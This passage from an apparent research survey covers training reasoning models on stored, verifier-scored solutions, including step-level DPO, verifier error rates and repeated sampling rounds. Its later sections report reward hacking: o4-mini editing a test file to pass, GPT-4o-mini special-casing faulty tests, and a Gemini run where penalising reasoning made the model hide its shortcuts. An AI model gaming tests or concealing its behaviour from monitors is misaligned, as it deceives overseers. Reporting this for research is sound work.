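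The proof requires both steps in a pair to follow the same opening, and the better step to be preferred with a probability that depends on the difference in advantage. In practice, the step that sampling identifies as harmful is always rejected, so the loss again has no finite end point. Setlur and colleagues' written algorithm also departs from the proof by pairing a complete correct solution with the wrong one up to its harmful step. This penalises the sound opening of the wrong solution too, although they say that their data followed Self-Explore's procedure, which avoids the problem. The equivalence therefore helps explain why the method can work, but it doesn't guarantee the result of a particular run.

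*GPO* (2025) proves a similar equivalence and reports that its step-focused version of DPO beat plain DPO on all seven scores listed, by 1.1 to 6.7 percentage points.

### When the starting model has memorised its data

Step values come from the model's own continuations, so they are misleading when the model has memorised the training problems. Setlur and colleagues studied this with GPT-2, a small language model, on a path-finding puzzle. Two paths lead away from a central node, and the model must write out the one that ends at a given node. Only the first move is hard, because after that the model can copy the rest from the input. Under supervised training, the model tends to memorise the first move for each training graph instead of learning to work backwards from the end.

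Per-step DPO sharply reduced test error when it started from the 60- and 200-iteration checkpoints of a supervised run. When it started from the 580-iteration checkpoint of the same run, test error was no lower than with further supervised training. By then the model nearly always made the right first move on training graphs, so continuations sampled after that move succeeded and revealed no errors to correct.

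For the same reason, solutions sampled from an over-trained model may include few useful failures. In the mathematics experiments, Setlur and colleagues used only two epochs of training for the model that generated the new solutions, but five when measuring the accuracy of supervised training.

### Ways to find the error

*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) looks for the first wrong step by having a person or GPT-4 check the model's numbered steps in order. The model then writes new continuations from the last correct step, which supply a correct alternative to the wrong one. The problem and all the steps before the error become the prompt, and ordinary DPO compares the two versions of the next step.

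In the jacket example, the prompt would include the $10 discount and the $30 price. Training would favour "the tax is $3" over "the tax is $4" without comparing the rest of the solution. With about 10,000 such pairs and fewer than 500 training steps, models with over 70 billion parameters gained nearly 3 percentage points on MATH. Lai and colleagues also found that corrections written by the model itself worked better than ones written by people or GPT-4.

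Self-Explore builds the same kind of prompt, but it rejects only the first pit and favours a complete correct continuation. Hwang and colleagues compared this with other ways of using the same data on DeepSeekMath-7B:

| Preferred text | Rejected text | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole correct solution | Whole wrong solution | 74.8% | 34.9% |
| Correct continuation | First pit only | 78.5% | 37.7% |
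| Next correct step only | First pit only | 75.7% | 35.8% |
| Correct continuation | First pit and everything after it | 75.9% | 36.8% |

The method in the third row, which is closest to Step-DPO, improves only slightly on using whole solutions. Most of Self-Explore's advantage depended on training the model on a complete correct continuation. The last row supports not penalising the later steps, since steps after an error can be sound reasoning from a wrong number.

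In the whole-solution runs, the rejected solutions at first ended with a conclusion such as "The answer is 34". Training on them badly damaged the model, which then often wrote conclusions that contradicted its own reasoning. This probably happened because both solutions in a pair ended in almost the same words, which DPO rewarded and penalised at once. Hwang and colleagues fixed the problem by removing the conclusion and the end token from all rejected solutions.

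Self-Explore made the model more accurate but less varied. Averaged over 100 samples per MATH problem, accuracy was 36.7%, compared with 33.7% for plain DPO and 33.6% for filtering. But its pass@k for large k was lower than the filtered model's, and the filtered model did better under majority voting with as few as six samples. Setlur and colleagues found that per-step DPO improved pass@5, so the loss of variety may matter only with more attempts.

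Some researchers object to concentrating on the first error. *CPL* (2024) argues that this explores too little of the space of possible reasoning. Its method, Step-APO, puts advantage estimates into the DPO loss because the gap in advantage varies greatly between pairs. Xu, Mao and colleagues, in *Full-Step-DPO*, point out that Step-DPO ignores the other steps and relies on people or GPT-4. They train a process reward model to score individual steps and use its scores across the whole solution.

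*Step-Controlled DPO* generates wrong solutions that go wrong from a chosen step, so there is no need to search for the errors. However, these errors may differ from the ones the model makes in ordinary use.

### Partial credit inside long failures

In long reasoning, a model may make and correct several errors, so the first wrong step can be a poor guide to what went wrong. Yang and colleagues' method, BCPG-NSA, labels every step of a wrong solution. A program splits the text into steps, and a large language model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and a process reward model evaluate each one. A step counts as correct only if both models rate it correct. A step that builds on an earlier error counts as wrong, but one that corrects the error or starts a new approach counts as correct.

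Training then multiplies the penalty on sound steps by a coefficient between −1 and 1. In a group of solutions with an average score of 0.8, a wrong step in a failed solution gets a weight of −0.8. With a coefficient of 0.5, a sound step in the same solution gets −0.4. A negative coefficient would reward sound steps. The main results use 0.5, so sound steps still lose probability, but more slowly. A separate penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

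Yang and colleagues tested this on a model with 14 billion parameters that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The pool had 32 solutions to each of 2,069 problems, and 14,896 of the 66,208 solutions were wrong. These are the averages on two AIME examinations, MATH-500 and a set of programming problems:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.1% |
| Filtering | 64.6% |
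| DPO | 65.8% |
| GRPO on the fixed pool | 66.6% |
| TOPR | 67.1% |
| Full penalty on every step of a failure | 67.4% |
| Half penalty on sound steps | 68.4% |

Filtering made the model worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already trained on many of the problems with better solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and that training on its own solutions partly overwrote what it had learned. The result still shows that imitating correct solutions can harm a model.

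The step labels added only 1.0 point to the average. The gains were largest on the AIME tests, at 1.7 and 2.4 points, but each test has only 30 problems. Even with 40 attempts per problem, random sampling alone could give a score a standard error of up to about 1.4 points, and variation between training runs would add to that. The improvement is more believable because all three ways of labelling the steps beat the full penalty on the combined AIME average, by 1.5 to 2.1 points, and a second round of sampling and training gave a similar lead. Performance peaked at an intermediate coefficient but remained above the full penalty even at −0.5.

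The labels were far from reliable. Claude accepted steps containing 65 million of the 118 million tokens in the failures, the process reward model accepted 38 million, and only 26 million were accepted by both, so the two disagreed on about 43% of the text. The three sets of labels still gave similar results, which suggests that softening the penalty on part of each failure matters more than knowing exactly which part is sound. Halving the penalty on randomly chosen steps would test this, but Yang and colleagues don't report such a control.

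### What the step labels cost

| Method | How it finds errors | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step DPO | Samples continuations | Five per step, for eight failures per problem |
| Self-Explore | Samples continuations | Four per step, until all four fail |
| Step-DPO | A person or GPT-4 reads the steps | Reading up to the first error, then sampling corrections |
| BCPG-NSA | Two models judge every step | Two judgements on about 118 million tokens of failures |

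For short solutions, sampling continuations takes little compute. Hwang and colleagues used 2.7 of their procedure's 41.2 GPU-hours to examine about 39,000 pairs with Mistral-7B. Using a stronger model to locate errors did not help much. On a smaller set of 5,800 pairs, accuracy on GSM8K was 68.5% when Mistral located its own errors and 69.1% when GPT-4 located and corrected them. Accuracy fell to 66.8% with DeepSeekMath, which solves more of these problems than Mistral, perhaps because its continuations were less like Mistral's own text.

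The number of tokens needed rises quickly with solution length. If a solution has 15 steps, sampling four continuations from each step takes about 30 times as many tokens as the solution itself, since the continuations average half its length. The failures in Yang and colleagues' pool averaged about 7,900 tokens, so a full search would take roughly 240,000 tokens for each one. A judge reads the text only once, but its mistakes then go into the training data.

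### Are plausible failures better?

Developers can choose wrong solutions that are more useful to learn from, instead of locating the error in each one. A model may learn little new from a solution that breaks off or contains an obvious mistake. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, cite a finding by Hamdan and Yuret (2025) that near misses are much more informative than random wrong answers. They also train a separate model to write convincing wrong solutions.

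They first trained a reward model to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, rewarding wrong answers more than correct ones. A well-formatted wrong answer earned 1 point, plus a bonus if the reward model and a second judge rated the reasoning highly. A correct answer earned only a small bonus for clear reasoning, and a badly formatted answer lost a point. The resulting model generated the rejected solutions for the DPO pairs, and the model being trained with DPO generated the correct ones.

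Di and colleagues applied these pairs to three models that had already had ordinary reinforcement learning. The abstract gives an average improvement of 2.03%, but the detailed results are smaller. The printed averages also divide the sum of seven scores by eight. Dividing by seven gives:

| Training after reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 36.7% | 28.0% |
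| DPO with ordinary failures | 44.4% | 32.3% | 27.4% |
| DPO with failures from a generator trained with an LLM judge | 44.2% | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| DPO with plausible failures | 45.6% | 37.4% | 28.3% |
| Fine-tuning on wrong solutions | 43.3% | 36.4% | 26.8% |

Plausible failures improved the three models' average scores by 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 percentage points. The larger Qwen model's gain came entirely from a 4.8-point rise on ARC's science questions, as the sum of its other six scores fell slightly. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 11.0% to 14.7%, but with ten attempts at each of 30 problems, that is only 11 more correct answers. Gains this small, from one training run per model, are not good evidence that plausible failures improve a model that has finished reinforcement learning.

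The comparison with ordinary failures is more favourable, since plausible failures did better on all three models, by 1.2, 5.0 and 0.9 points, though they may only have done less damage. The 5.0-point gap, on the 3-billion-parameter model, is mostly due to ordinary DPO doing badly there. The method also requires training a reward model and running reinforcement learning for the generator, so it loses much of the saving that makes a fixed pool attractive.

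In another, clearer experiment, Di and colleagues used the generator's output to train the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct directly. Average accuracy in mathematics rose from 33.3% to 34.5% when the generator's answers had to be wrong, but fell to 27.0% without that requirement. The rejected texts could then include correct solutions, so a generator of convincing failures needs at least a strict answer check.

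The preference for plausible failures can be partly reconciled with the evidence that pairs work better when their two texts differ more. Di and colleagues measured plausibility by the reward model's score, and two solutions can be equally convincing without sharing many words. When they do share a long opening, step-level methods remove the overlap from the pair by moving that opening into the prompt.

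### Imitating wrong solutions

A model can also learn by imitating failures. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters on 19,000 of DeepSeek-R1's solutions. One version used only solutions with correct answers and the other only solutions with wrong answers, for the same problems:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Wrong solutions | 41.7% | 34.0% |
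| Correct solutions | 52.8% | 39.4% |

Training only on solutions with wrong final answers produced most of the improvement on the 2024 test. The model still learned from them to reason at length, check its work and try other approaches. Correct solutions worked clearly better, though, so the result doesn't justify preferring wrong ones when both are available.

*Learning from Mistakes*, a 2026 paper by Tian and colleagues, found that fine-tuning on wrong reasoning can improve performance outside the training domain. Di and colleagues tested that approach on their three models after reinforcement learning in mathematics. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 2.0 points for the larger Qwen model, 0.9 for the smaller one and 2.7 for Llama. On the two science tests, which were outside the training domain, average accuracy fell by 1.2 points for the larger Qwen model but rose by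 1.2 for the smaller one and 2.3 for Llama.

This only weakly supports the claim. One of the two science tests, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions, and each model answered them once, so a score has a standard error of more than 3 points. A loss in mathematics and a small gain elsewhere could also mean that the fine-tuning partly undid the model's specialisation.

Imitating failed solutions and penalising them can both work because the models involved differ in what they can already do. When a model is trained to imitate a solution, the tokens it already predicts with near certainty produce almost no gradient. A model that has never reasoned at length assigns low probability to much of a long failed solution, and most of what it learns there may be useful. Once it can write such reasoning fluently, the correct steps produce little gradient, and a larger share comes from tokens it still considers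 unlikely, including the errors.

Yang and colleagues' two experiments fit this explanation. The model without long reasoning gained over 30 points on the 2024 AIME by imitating failures, while the one that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1 improved on average when training penalised them. The earlier result on human-written programs also fits, since the smallest model did better with a small positive weight on failed programs than with a negative one. A direct test would compare imitating and penalising the same failures at several stages of one model's training.

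## What happens when the verifier is wrong or incomplete

All of these methods depend on a verifier, which can accept a wrong answer, reject a right one, or judge the answer correctly while ignoring how the model reached it. If it accepts wrong answers, filtering keeps them and the model is trained to imitate them. Filtering only loses some data when the verifier rejects right answers, but methods that also train on failures penalise those right answers.

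### Small error rates, large effects

Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of wrong solutions and rejects 10% of correct ones, whatever the problem. Of 1,000 solutions to a hard problem with a true pass rate of 0.05, 50 are correct and 950 are wrong. The verifier accepts 45 of the correct ones and about 48 of the wrong ones, so only 49% of the accepted solutions are correct. If the true pass rate is 0.90, the verifier rejects 90 of the 900 correct solutions and 95 of the 100 wrong ones, so only 51% of the rejected solutions are wrong. For a true pass rate $p$, the two shares are

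$$\frac{0.90\,p}{0.90\,p+0.05\,(1-p)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.95\,(1-p)}{0.95\,(1-p)+0.10\,p}$$

| True pass rate | Accepted solutions that are correct | Rejected solutions that are wrong | Pairs that prefer a correct solution to a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49% | 99% | 48% |
| 0.30 | 89% | 96% | 85% |
| 0.50 | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| 0.90 | 99% | 51% | 51% |

Verifier errors therefore affect filtering most on hard problems. On easy problems, filtering loses a tenth of the correct solutions but still keeps plenty of them. Methods that use failures are affected in the same way on hard problems, but on easy problems about half of the solutions they penalise are correct.

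Under 1% of pairs are the wrong way round at every pass rate in the table. Most faulty pairs contain two wrong solutions on hard problems or two correct ones on easy problems. Such pairs can still do harm, as pairs of two refusals did in the experiment by Razin and colleagues.

A training set that is 49% correct is still far better than the raw samples, of which only 5% are correct. But balancing the set towards hard problems brings in more errors. With equal numbers of problems at pass rates of 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95, about 5% of the training set is wrong if filtering keeps everything the verifier accepts, and 19% is wrong if it keeps the same number of accepted solutions from each type of problem. When the model can't solve a problem at all, every accepted solution is wrong, and sampling until the verifier accepts one takes 20 attempts on average.

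### Measured error rates

Rule-based answer matchers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three common matchers for mathematics, and over 99% of the solutions they accepted were correct. But the share of correct solutions they accepted dropped to 78% on a harder dataset, and they made more mistakes on solutions from stronger models.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. In one of them, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms and tested four configurations of widely used checkers on them. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. One also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger. Another study, *TinyV* (2026), examined 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5% were correct, so the 49%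 in the easy-problem example is plausible.

Unit tests more often err by accepting wrong programs, because they try only some of the possible inputs. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the original tests for MBPP accept 15.3% of a base model's programs that a longer set of tests rejects. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong, so the longer tests had faults too. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, Rajan (2026) built an attacker that kept revising its attempts and found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. In the same study, 61.9% of the repairs that language models wrote for weak tests had the opposite fault and rejected the correct patch.

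Model judges tend to accept too many wrong answers, though not all of them do. The first two rows of the table below come from measurements by Cai and colleagues on the MATH-500 problems. The third comes from El Mansouri and colleagues, who used artificially corrupted wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report both sets of measurements. The last two columns apply these rates to the hard and easy problems from the example.

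| Verifier | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected | Accepted solutions that are correct, pass rate 0.05 | Rejected solutions that are wrong, pass rate 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 100% | 52% |
| Language model as judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 12% | 31% |
| Reward model (AceMath-7B-RM) | 2.0% | 39.2% | 62% | 22% |

With this judge, nearly nine in ten accepted solutions to a hard problem would be wrong. Filtering with the rule-based checker would produce clean data, but about half of the solutions it rejected for an easy problem would be correct.

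Real error rates also vary with the problem and with the model that wrote the solution. Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a verifier without a reference answer. It rejected 49.0% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of correct solutions to the easiest quarter. With a verifier like that, penalising rejected solutions to easy problems is fairly safe, but filtering discards about half of the few correct solutions to hard ones. The same verifier caught 68% of wrong solutions from a weak model and only 17% from a strong one. Error rates measured on one model's solutions may therefore be badly wrong for another's.

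### Random and repeatable errors

If errors are random, the verifier's average score for a solution with true score $r$ is

$$0.05 + (1-0.05-0.10)\,r = 0.05 + 0.85\,r$$

In online training with a baseline, the constant 0.05 cancels, and the difference in expected reward between correct and wrong solutions shrinks to 0.85 of what an error-free verifier would give, so learning slows but keeps its direction. Rad and colleagues (2026) predicted this from theory and confirmed it in online training on code, according to Gupta and Joshi. They also found that false acceptances harmed training more than false rejections when both shrank the signal equally.

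Online training can tolerate a lot of this noise. Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for 40% of the training questions, and Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%.

These results don't carry over directly to a fixed pool. Filtering has no baseline, so the constant 0.05 remains as a reward for imitating every stored solution, right or wrong. In the running example, filtering would end at 0.59 for A, 0.30 for B, 0.10 for C and 0.02 for D. The pass rate would stop at 0.89 instead of reaching 1.

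Real verifiers also tend to repeat their errors. A matcher that can't parse fractions rejects every solution that ends in one, and a wrong answer key makes the verifier reject every correct solution to that problem. Suppose the key for the running example lists C's answer by mistake. The verifier then accepts C and rejects A, B and D. Filtering keeps only C for training, and C is the preferred solution in every preference pair.

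If the answer key is wrong and none of the four solutions matches it, filtering and pair training skip the problem because no solution is marked correct. A method that weights failures without pairs would still penalise all four solutions, including the correct ones. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) draws a similar distinction for online training between wrong labels that the model can reproduce, which get reinforced, and those it never reproduces, which only waste data.

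Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measured how much reproducible wrong labels harm online training. They rechecked the data from earlier studies that had reported nearly normal results with 100% wrong labels, and found that some of the labels were correct. When the labels really were wrong, models did 8–10% worse on mathematics than with clean labels, and algorithms meant to cope with noise did no better than basic GRPO. In a task that turns questions into database queries, ordinary human annotation errors reduced performance by 5–12%.

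The most damaging errors are false acceptances that a model can learn to trigger. Egashira and colleagues (2026), whose experiments Gupta and Joshi summarise, trained models online on arithmetic with a verifier that wrongly accepted any response containing a particular word. When the word was "python", pass@1 ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a sound verifier. When the verifier accepted responses that opened with "Certainly", pass@1 stalled at 64.3%. When the fault occurred only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

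With a fixed pool, the verifier finishes scoring before training starts, so the model can't search for new loopholes, though it can still learn any that the pool already contains.

### Experiments with faulty offline pools

Nearly all the noise experiments in Gupta and Joshi's review used online training with GRPO or PPO. The offline tests below concern filtering, and none uses DPO or a separately weighted loss with corrupted labels. For those methods, the evidence for the danger on easy problems comes from arithmetic and related results, such as the refusal experiment.

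*HARDTESTGEN* (2025) presents a way to write stronger tests for programming problems, and used those tests to sort a pool of solutions. It then trained three copies of Qwen3-4B on 5,000 solutions each, one on solutions that passed the tests, one on solutions that failed, and one on solutions drawn at random from the pool. Training on passing solutions clearly improved pass@5 and pass@10, but even these solutions lowered pass@1 slightly. Failing solutions lowered the scores more, and random ones lowered pass@1 the most.

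Bansal and colleagues also fine-tuned models on solutions filtered with a model verifier and on unfiltered solutions. Over 65% of the Gemma2 models' unfiltered solutions to MATH problems were wrong. When the unfiltered solutions came from Gemini Flash instead, two of the fine-tuned models did better with 5 solutions per problem than with 35.

A much smaller share of bad solutions can matter later. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file containing its answer and the file containing the test, so it can pass by solving the problem or by changing the test to approve anything. An exact check of the arithmetic, hidden from the model, shows which it did.

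OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and ordinary filtering kept the 15,599 that passed the test. In about 1.2% of those, the model had cheated. It sometimes did this when it couldn't find a correct solution, so the false acceptances came from problems hard for it, as in the arithmetic above.

After fine-tuning on this pool, the students hardly ever cheated. When Khalifa and colleagues then trained them with GRPO and used the test as the reward, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated in 80–90% of attempts at their peak. Neither learned to cheat when the same online training started from the original model. Llama-3.1-8B cheated in almost no attempts from either starting point.

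A second experiment varied the share of cheating solutions in a pool fixed at 2,000 solutions. For Qwen2.5-3B, cheating levelled off at about 19% of attempts when 5% of the pool had cheated, and at roughly 45–52% when 10% or 20% had. Llama-3.2-3B ended near 80% in all three cases.

Removing the cheating solutions before fine-tuning prevented the problem. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then almost never cheated during the online stage, and it truly solved about 78% of the problems, the best result of any remedy tested. The experiment covers only one obvious kind of cheating in a small task. The harm appeared only after further online training, so a developer who tested the model straight after filtering would have missed it.

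### Behaviour the verifier doesn't score

Even a verifier that judges every answer correctly leaves much of a solution unscored. Filtering trains the model to copy the whole solution, including unscored errors such as the flawed step in solution B.

Azarbal and colleagues (2025) tested this directly with an offline pool in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the visible test cases was wrong, so the model could pass every test only by writing a special case for it. While collecting solutions, they also told the model to pass the tests even if that took special-casing, and it special-cased 28% of the time. They drew ten samples per problem to find honest solutions, removed the remaining hacks with a model judge, then checked the data by hand and caught two or three that the judge had missed. The final training set had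 146 solutions.

They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these honest solutions with the instruction removed from the prompt. On new problems of the same kind, the model special-cased more often than before training. When they left the instruction in during training, the rate went down.

The written reasoning suggests a likely explanation. In half of the accepted solutions it mentioned the test cases, in 32% it included an intention to pass them, and in 20% it noted that one of them was wrong. The instruction had led the model to reason this way, and training without the instruction taught it to do so unprompted.

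Training on the same solutions also increased special-casing in GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which often special-cased before training, did it less afterwards. But in every model, removing the instruction led to more special-casing than keeping it. Azarbal and colleagues tested only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they did not train on the code without the reasoning, which would have shown whether the reasoning was responsible. They think this effect is almost certainly not why current leading models cheat on tests.

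Developers often change the prompt between sampling and training. STaR, for instance, removes its hints before training. This could teach a model to write justifications for answers it hasn't worked out, and an answer check wouldn't detect the problem.

Models seem to pick up some traits from training data that has no visible connection to those traits, an effect Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues prompted a teacher model to have a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on the numbers sometimes acquired the trait, even though the numbers contained no reference to it. The 2025 study found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

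Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. The later paper's title attributes it to LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the paper concentrates on models with public weights, and its explanation may not cover the GPT results. Until this is settled, it's safer not to sample a pool from a model that has been given an unwanted trait, even if every answer is correct.

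A result from Google suggests caution about penalising unwanted reasoning to stop it spreading through accepted solutions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts less, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

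*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while solutions with signs of hacking became 26% more common. If these figures count the same hacks, hacks the model didn't mention became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often as before.

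Google's run did not use an offline pool, but a developer could create similar pressure offline by filtering out every solution that mentions a shortcut, or by putting such solutions in the rejected half of a pair. Either rule favours solutions that take a shortcut without mentioning it. Looking for the shortcut itself first is safer. In the Countdown task, simply comparing the files before and after would reveal any change to the test.

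### Checking the pool before training

A fixed pool has the advantage that developers can check it for verifier errors as carefully as they like before training starts. The best places to look are accepted solutions to hard problems and rejected solutions to easy ones, because errors make up the largest share of the verdicts there.

An audit has to be fairly large to find rare faults. If 1.2% of accepted solutions cheat, as in the Countdown pool, a random sample of 100 has a 30% chance of containing none, and a sample of about 250 lowers that chance to 5%. Sampling mainly from the hardest problems should find the cheating solutions sooner.

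The audit also estimates the false-acceptance rate, which helps in deciding which problems to keep. If the verifier accepts 5% of wrong solutions, a problem the model can never solve has an observed pass rate of about 0.05, and one with a true pass rate of 0.05 has an observed rate of about 0.10. The two are hard to tell apart with a few dozen samples. Leaving out problems in this range discards some useful hard ones but also removes those whose accepted solutions are all wrong.

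Sometimes a few faulty checks cause many of the verifier's errors. In Zhang (2026), another study in Gupta and Joshi's review, repairing the 18 worst test sets for MBPP cut the number of wrongly accepted programs by about half.

A second verifier can check more of the pool than people can. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently. On the hard problem, requiring both to accept a solution raises the share of correct ones from 49% to 94%, but also loses 19% of the correct solutions instead of 10%. On the easy problem, penalising only solutions that both reject raises the share of wrong ones among those penalised from 51% to 91%. Solutions on which the verifiers disagree can be left out.

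The second check doesn't have to cover every answer. *TinyV* used a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters only when the rule-based one rejected an answer, which raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each online training step by 6%. A more accurate verifier doesn't always help as much. Gupta and Joshi also report that xVerify, a model far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker, improved the trained model by only 0.8 points when it supplied the reward.

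Two verifiers often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026) estimated that a panel of nine leading model judges was worth only about two independent votes. A second judge therefore catches fewer of the first judge's errors than it would if their mistakes were independent. A different kind of check, such as an answer matcher or a longer set of tests, is more likely to catch what the first judge missed.

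## Repeating the cycle and ordering the training stages

A pool of scored outputs becomes less useful as the model trains on it, even if the verifier made no errors, because the outputs show what an earlier version of the model could and couldn't do.

In the running example, the pool still holds six copies of the common mistake C after the model has nearly stopped producing it. TOPR's fading weights avoid penalising C too heavily, but reweighting cannot add examples of mistakes that the model started making after the pool was sampled.

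Stored correct solutions become outdated in a different way. In the running example, a new pool would still contain A and B in the ratio 2:1, so filtering would have the same target. A new pool helps with problems for which the old one had few or no correct solutions. If the model solves a hard problem 2% of the time, 32 samples have a 48% chance of including at least one correct solution. If training on other problems raises that pass rate to 10%, the chance for another 32 samples is 97%.

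Fresh sampling also moves pair training away from problems the model has mastered, because each pair needs a failed answer and new samples for those problems rarely include one. A stored pool, however, keeps supplying old pairs for them.

### How often to sample again

Developers choose how many solutions to put in each pool and how many updates to make before replacing it. Yuan and colleagues sampled once, drawing about 750,000 solutions in all. Shao and colleagues drew 64 solutions per problem in their GRPO training and made one update before sampling again.

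Many schedules lie between these. In each round of *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) drew 240,000 solutions, 32 for each of 7,500 MATH problems, and completed a full fine-tuning run before the next round. Chaudhry also included a three-round version of filtering. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small reasoning model, describes much smaller pools of 5,632 solutions, eight for each of 704 problems. Each pool was used for 19 updates on average.

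Sampling more often doesn't have to increase the total number of samples, since the same number can be split into several small pools instead of one large one. Smaller pools do require switching between sampling and training more often. Making more updates per pool saves samples but means training on older data.

### Repeated filtering

Singh and colleagues called their method ReST-EM and tested it on Google's PaLM 2 models in 2023. They used MATH and the introductory problems from APPS, a programming benchmark. Each round had three steps:

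1. Sample 32 solutions to each MATH problem, or 64 to each APPS problem, at a temperature of 0.7.
2. Keep the correct ones, up to ten per problem.
3. Fine-tune the original base model on them, and use the result to sample the next pool.

Restarting from the base model each round preserved skills outside the training set. When Singh and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's model, accuracy on APPS was similar, but accuracy on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, was much lower. They also left out STaR's hints, because in early trials the hints produced many more solutions with correct answers but wrong reasoning.

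Several rounds did better than one with the same total number of samples. On MATH, the larger PaLM 2 model reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many solutions per problem. The three rounds required three fine-tuning runs instead of one. The 1.6-point difference may partly be noise. In another test, training on 4,000 problems did slightly worse than training on 2,000, which Singh and colleagues saw as a sign of variation between runs.

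On APPS, most of the improvement came in the first round, and the second made the model worse on both APPS and HumanEval, even though accuracy on the training problems kept rising. This is consistent with the expectation-maximisation argument, which guarantees improvement only on the problems in the pool. Further rounds add new solutions to the same problems. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS supplied only 2,342 training problems, less than a third as many as MATH.

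Yuan and colleagues found that their largest model gained nothing from its own solutions to GSM8K. But with ReST-EM, the larger PaLM 2 model gained slightly more on MATH than the smaller one, 6.3 points compared with 5.9. MATH is harder than GSM8K, so a strong model probably had more left to learn from it.

*DeepSeekMath* isolates the effect of fresh samples by training a 1.3-billion-parameter model in two ways, both of which imitate only correct solutions. Offline filtering uses solutions from the starting model, while online filtering uses solutions from the current one. The two performed about equally well early in training, and then online filtering did clearly better on both benchmarks. We should expect this if solutions become less useful as the model changes, because the starting and current models are nearly the same at first.

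GRPO did better still, but it used graded scores from a learned reward model, whereas both versions of filtering used a simple answer check. The extra gain therefore can't be attributed to penalising failures alone.

### When preference training needs fresh samples

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the benefit of fresh samples depends on how likely good responses are under the reference model. The first test used an artificial task in which a policy writes ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and each token has a known reward. For a fixed total number of samples, drawing small batches from recent policies worked better than drawing large batches less often. The difference was large when the reference policy rarely chose the best tokens and small when it already favoured them.

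They then trained language models to produce responses of a certain length. Using older samples slowed learning when the reward favoured very short responses, which the model seldom wrote, but made little difference when it favoured responses of average length.

The benefit of penalising bad responses followed the same pattern. Offline DPO was far better than fine-tuning on the preferred responses when the goal was short responses, and about equal when the goal was average length. Combining fresh samples with penalties helped further. DPO on pairs from the current policy learned faster than offline DPO and reached better results when good responses were rare.

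Tajwar and colleagues explain both effects by how quickly a method can shift probability between responses. Imitation trains the model to cover every good response in the data, while training with penalties or fresh samples tends to concentrate probability on a few of them and so moves the model away from the reference model faster. This concentration also makes the responses less varied, a drawback that the paper's reward scores wouldn't show.

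PPO performed about as well with eight updates per sample as with one, probably because clipping excludes samples that have become too off-policy. A method that imitates the best of several responses did better with two updates per sample than with one, but many more made the results worse.

None of these tasks involved reasoning checked by a verifier, so applying the results here requires some caution. The closest equivalent of a rare good response is a correct solution to a problem the model usually fails. Fresh samples should matter most for such problems, as long as the model sometimes solves them, because otherwise the samples contain no correct solution to prefer.

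### Several rounds of DPO

Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization had already used up to four rounds of DPO with an added likelihood term. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, used plain DPO for six rounds on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They took about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems, sampled new solutions each round and paired correct ones with incorrect ones. They compared the result with two models that other groups had trained from the same base model using online reinforcement learning:

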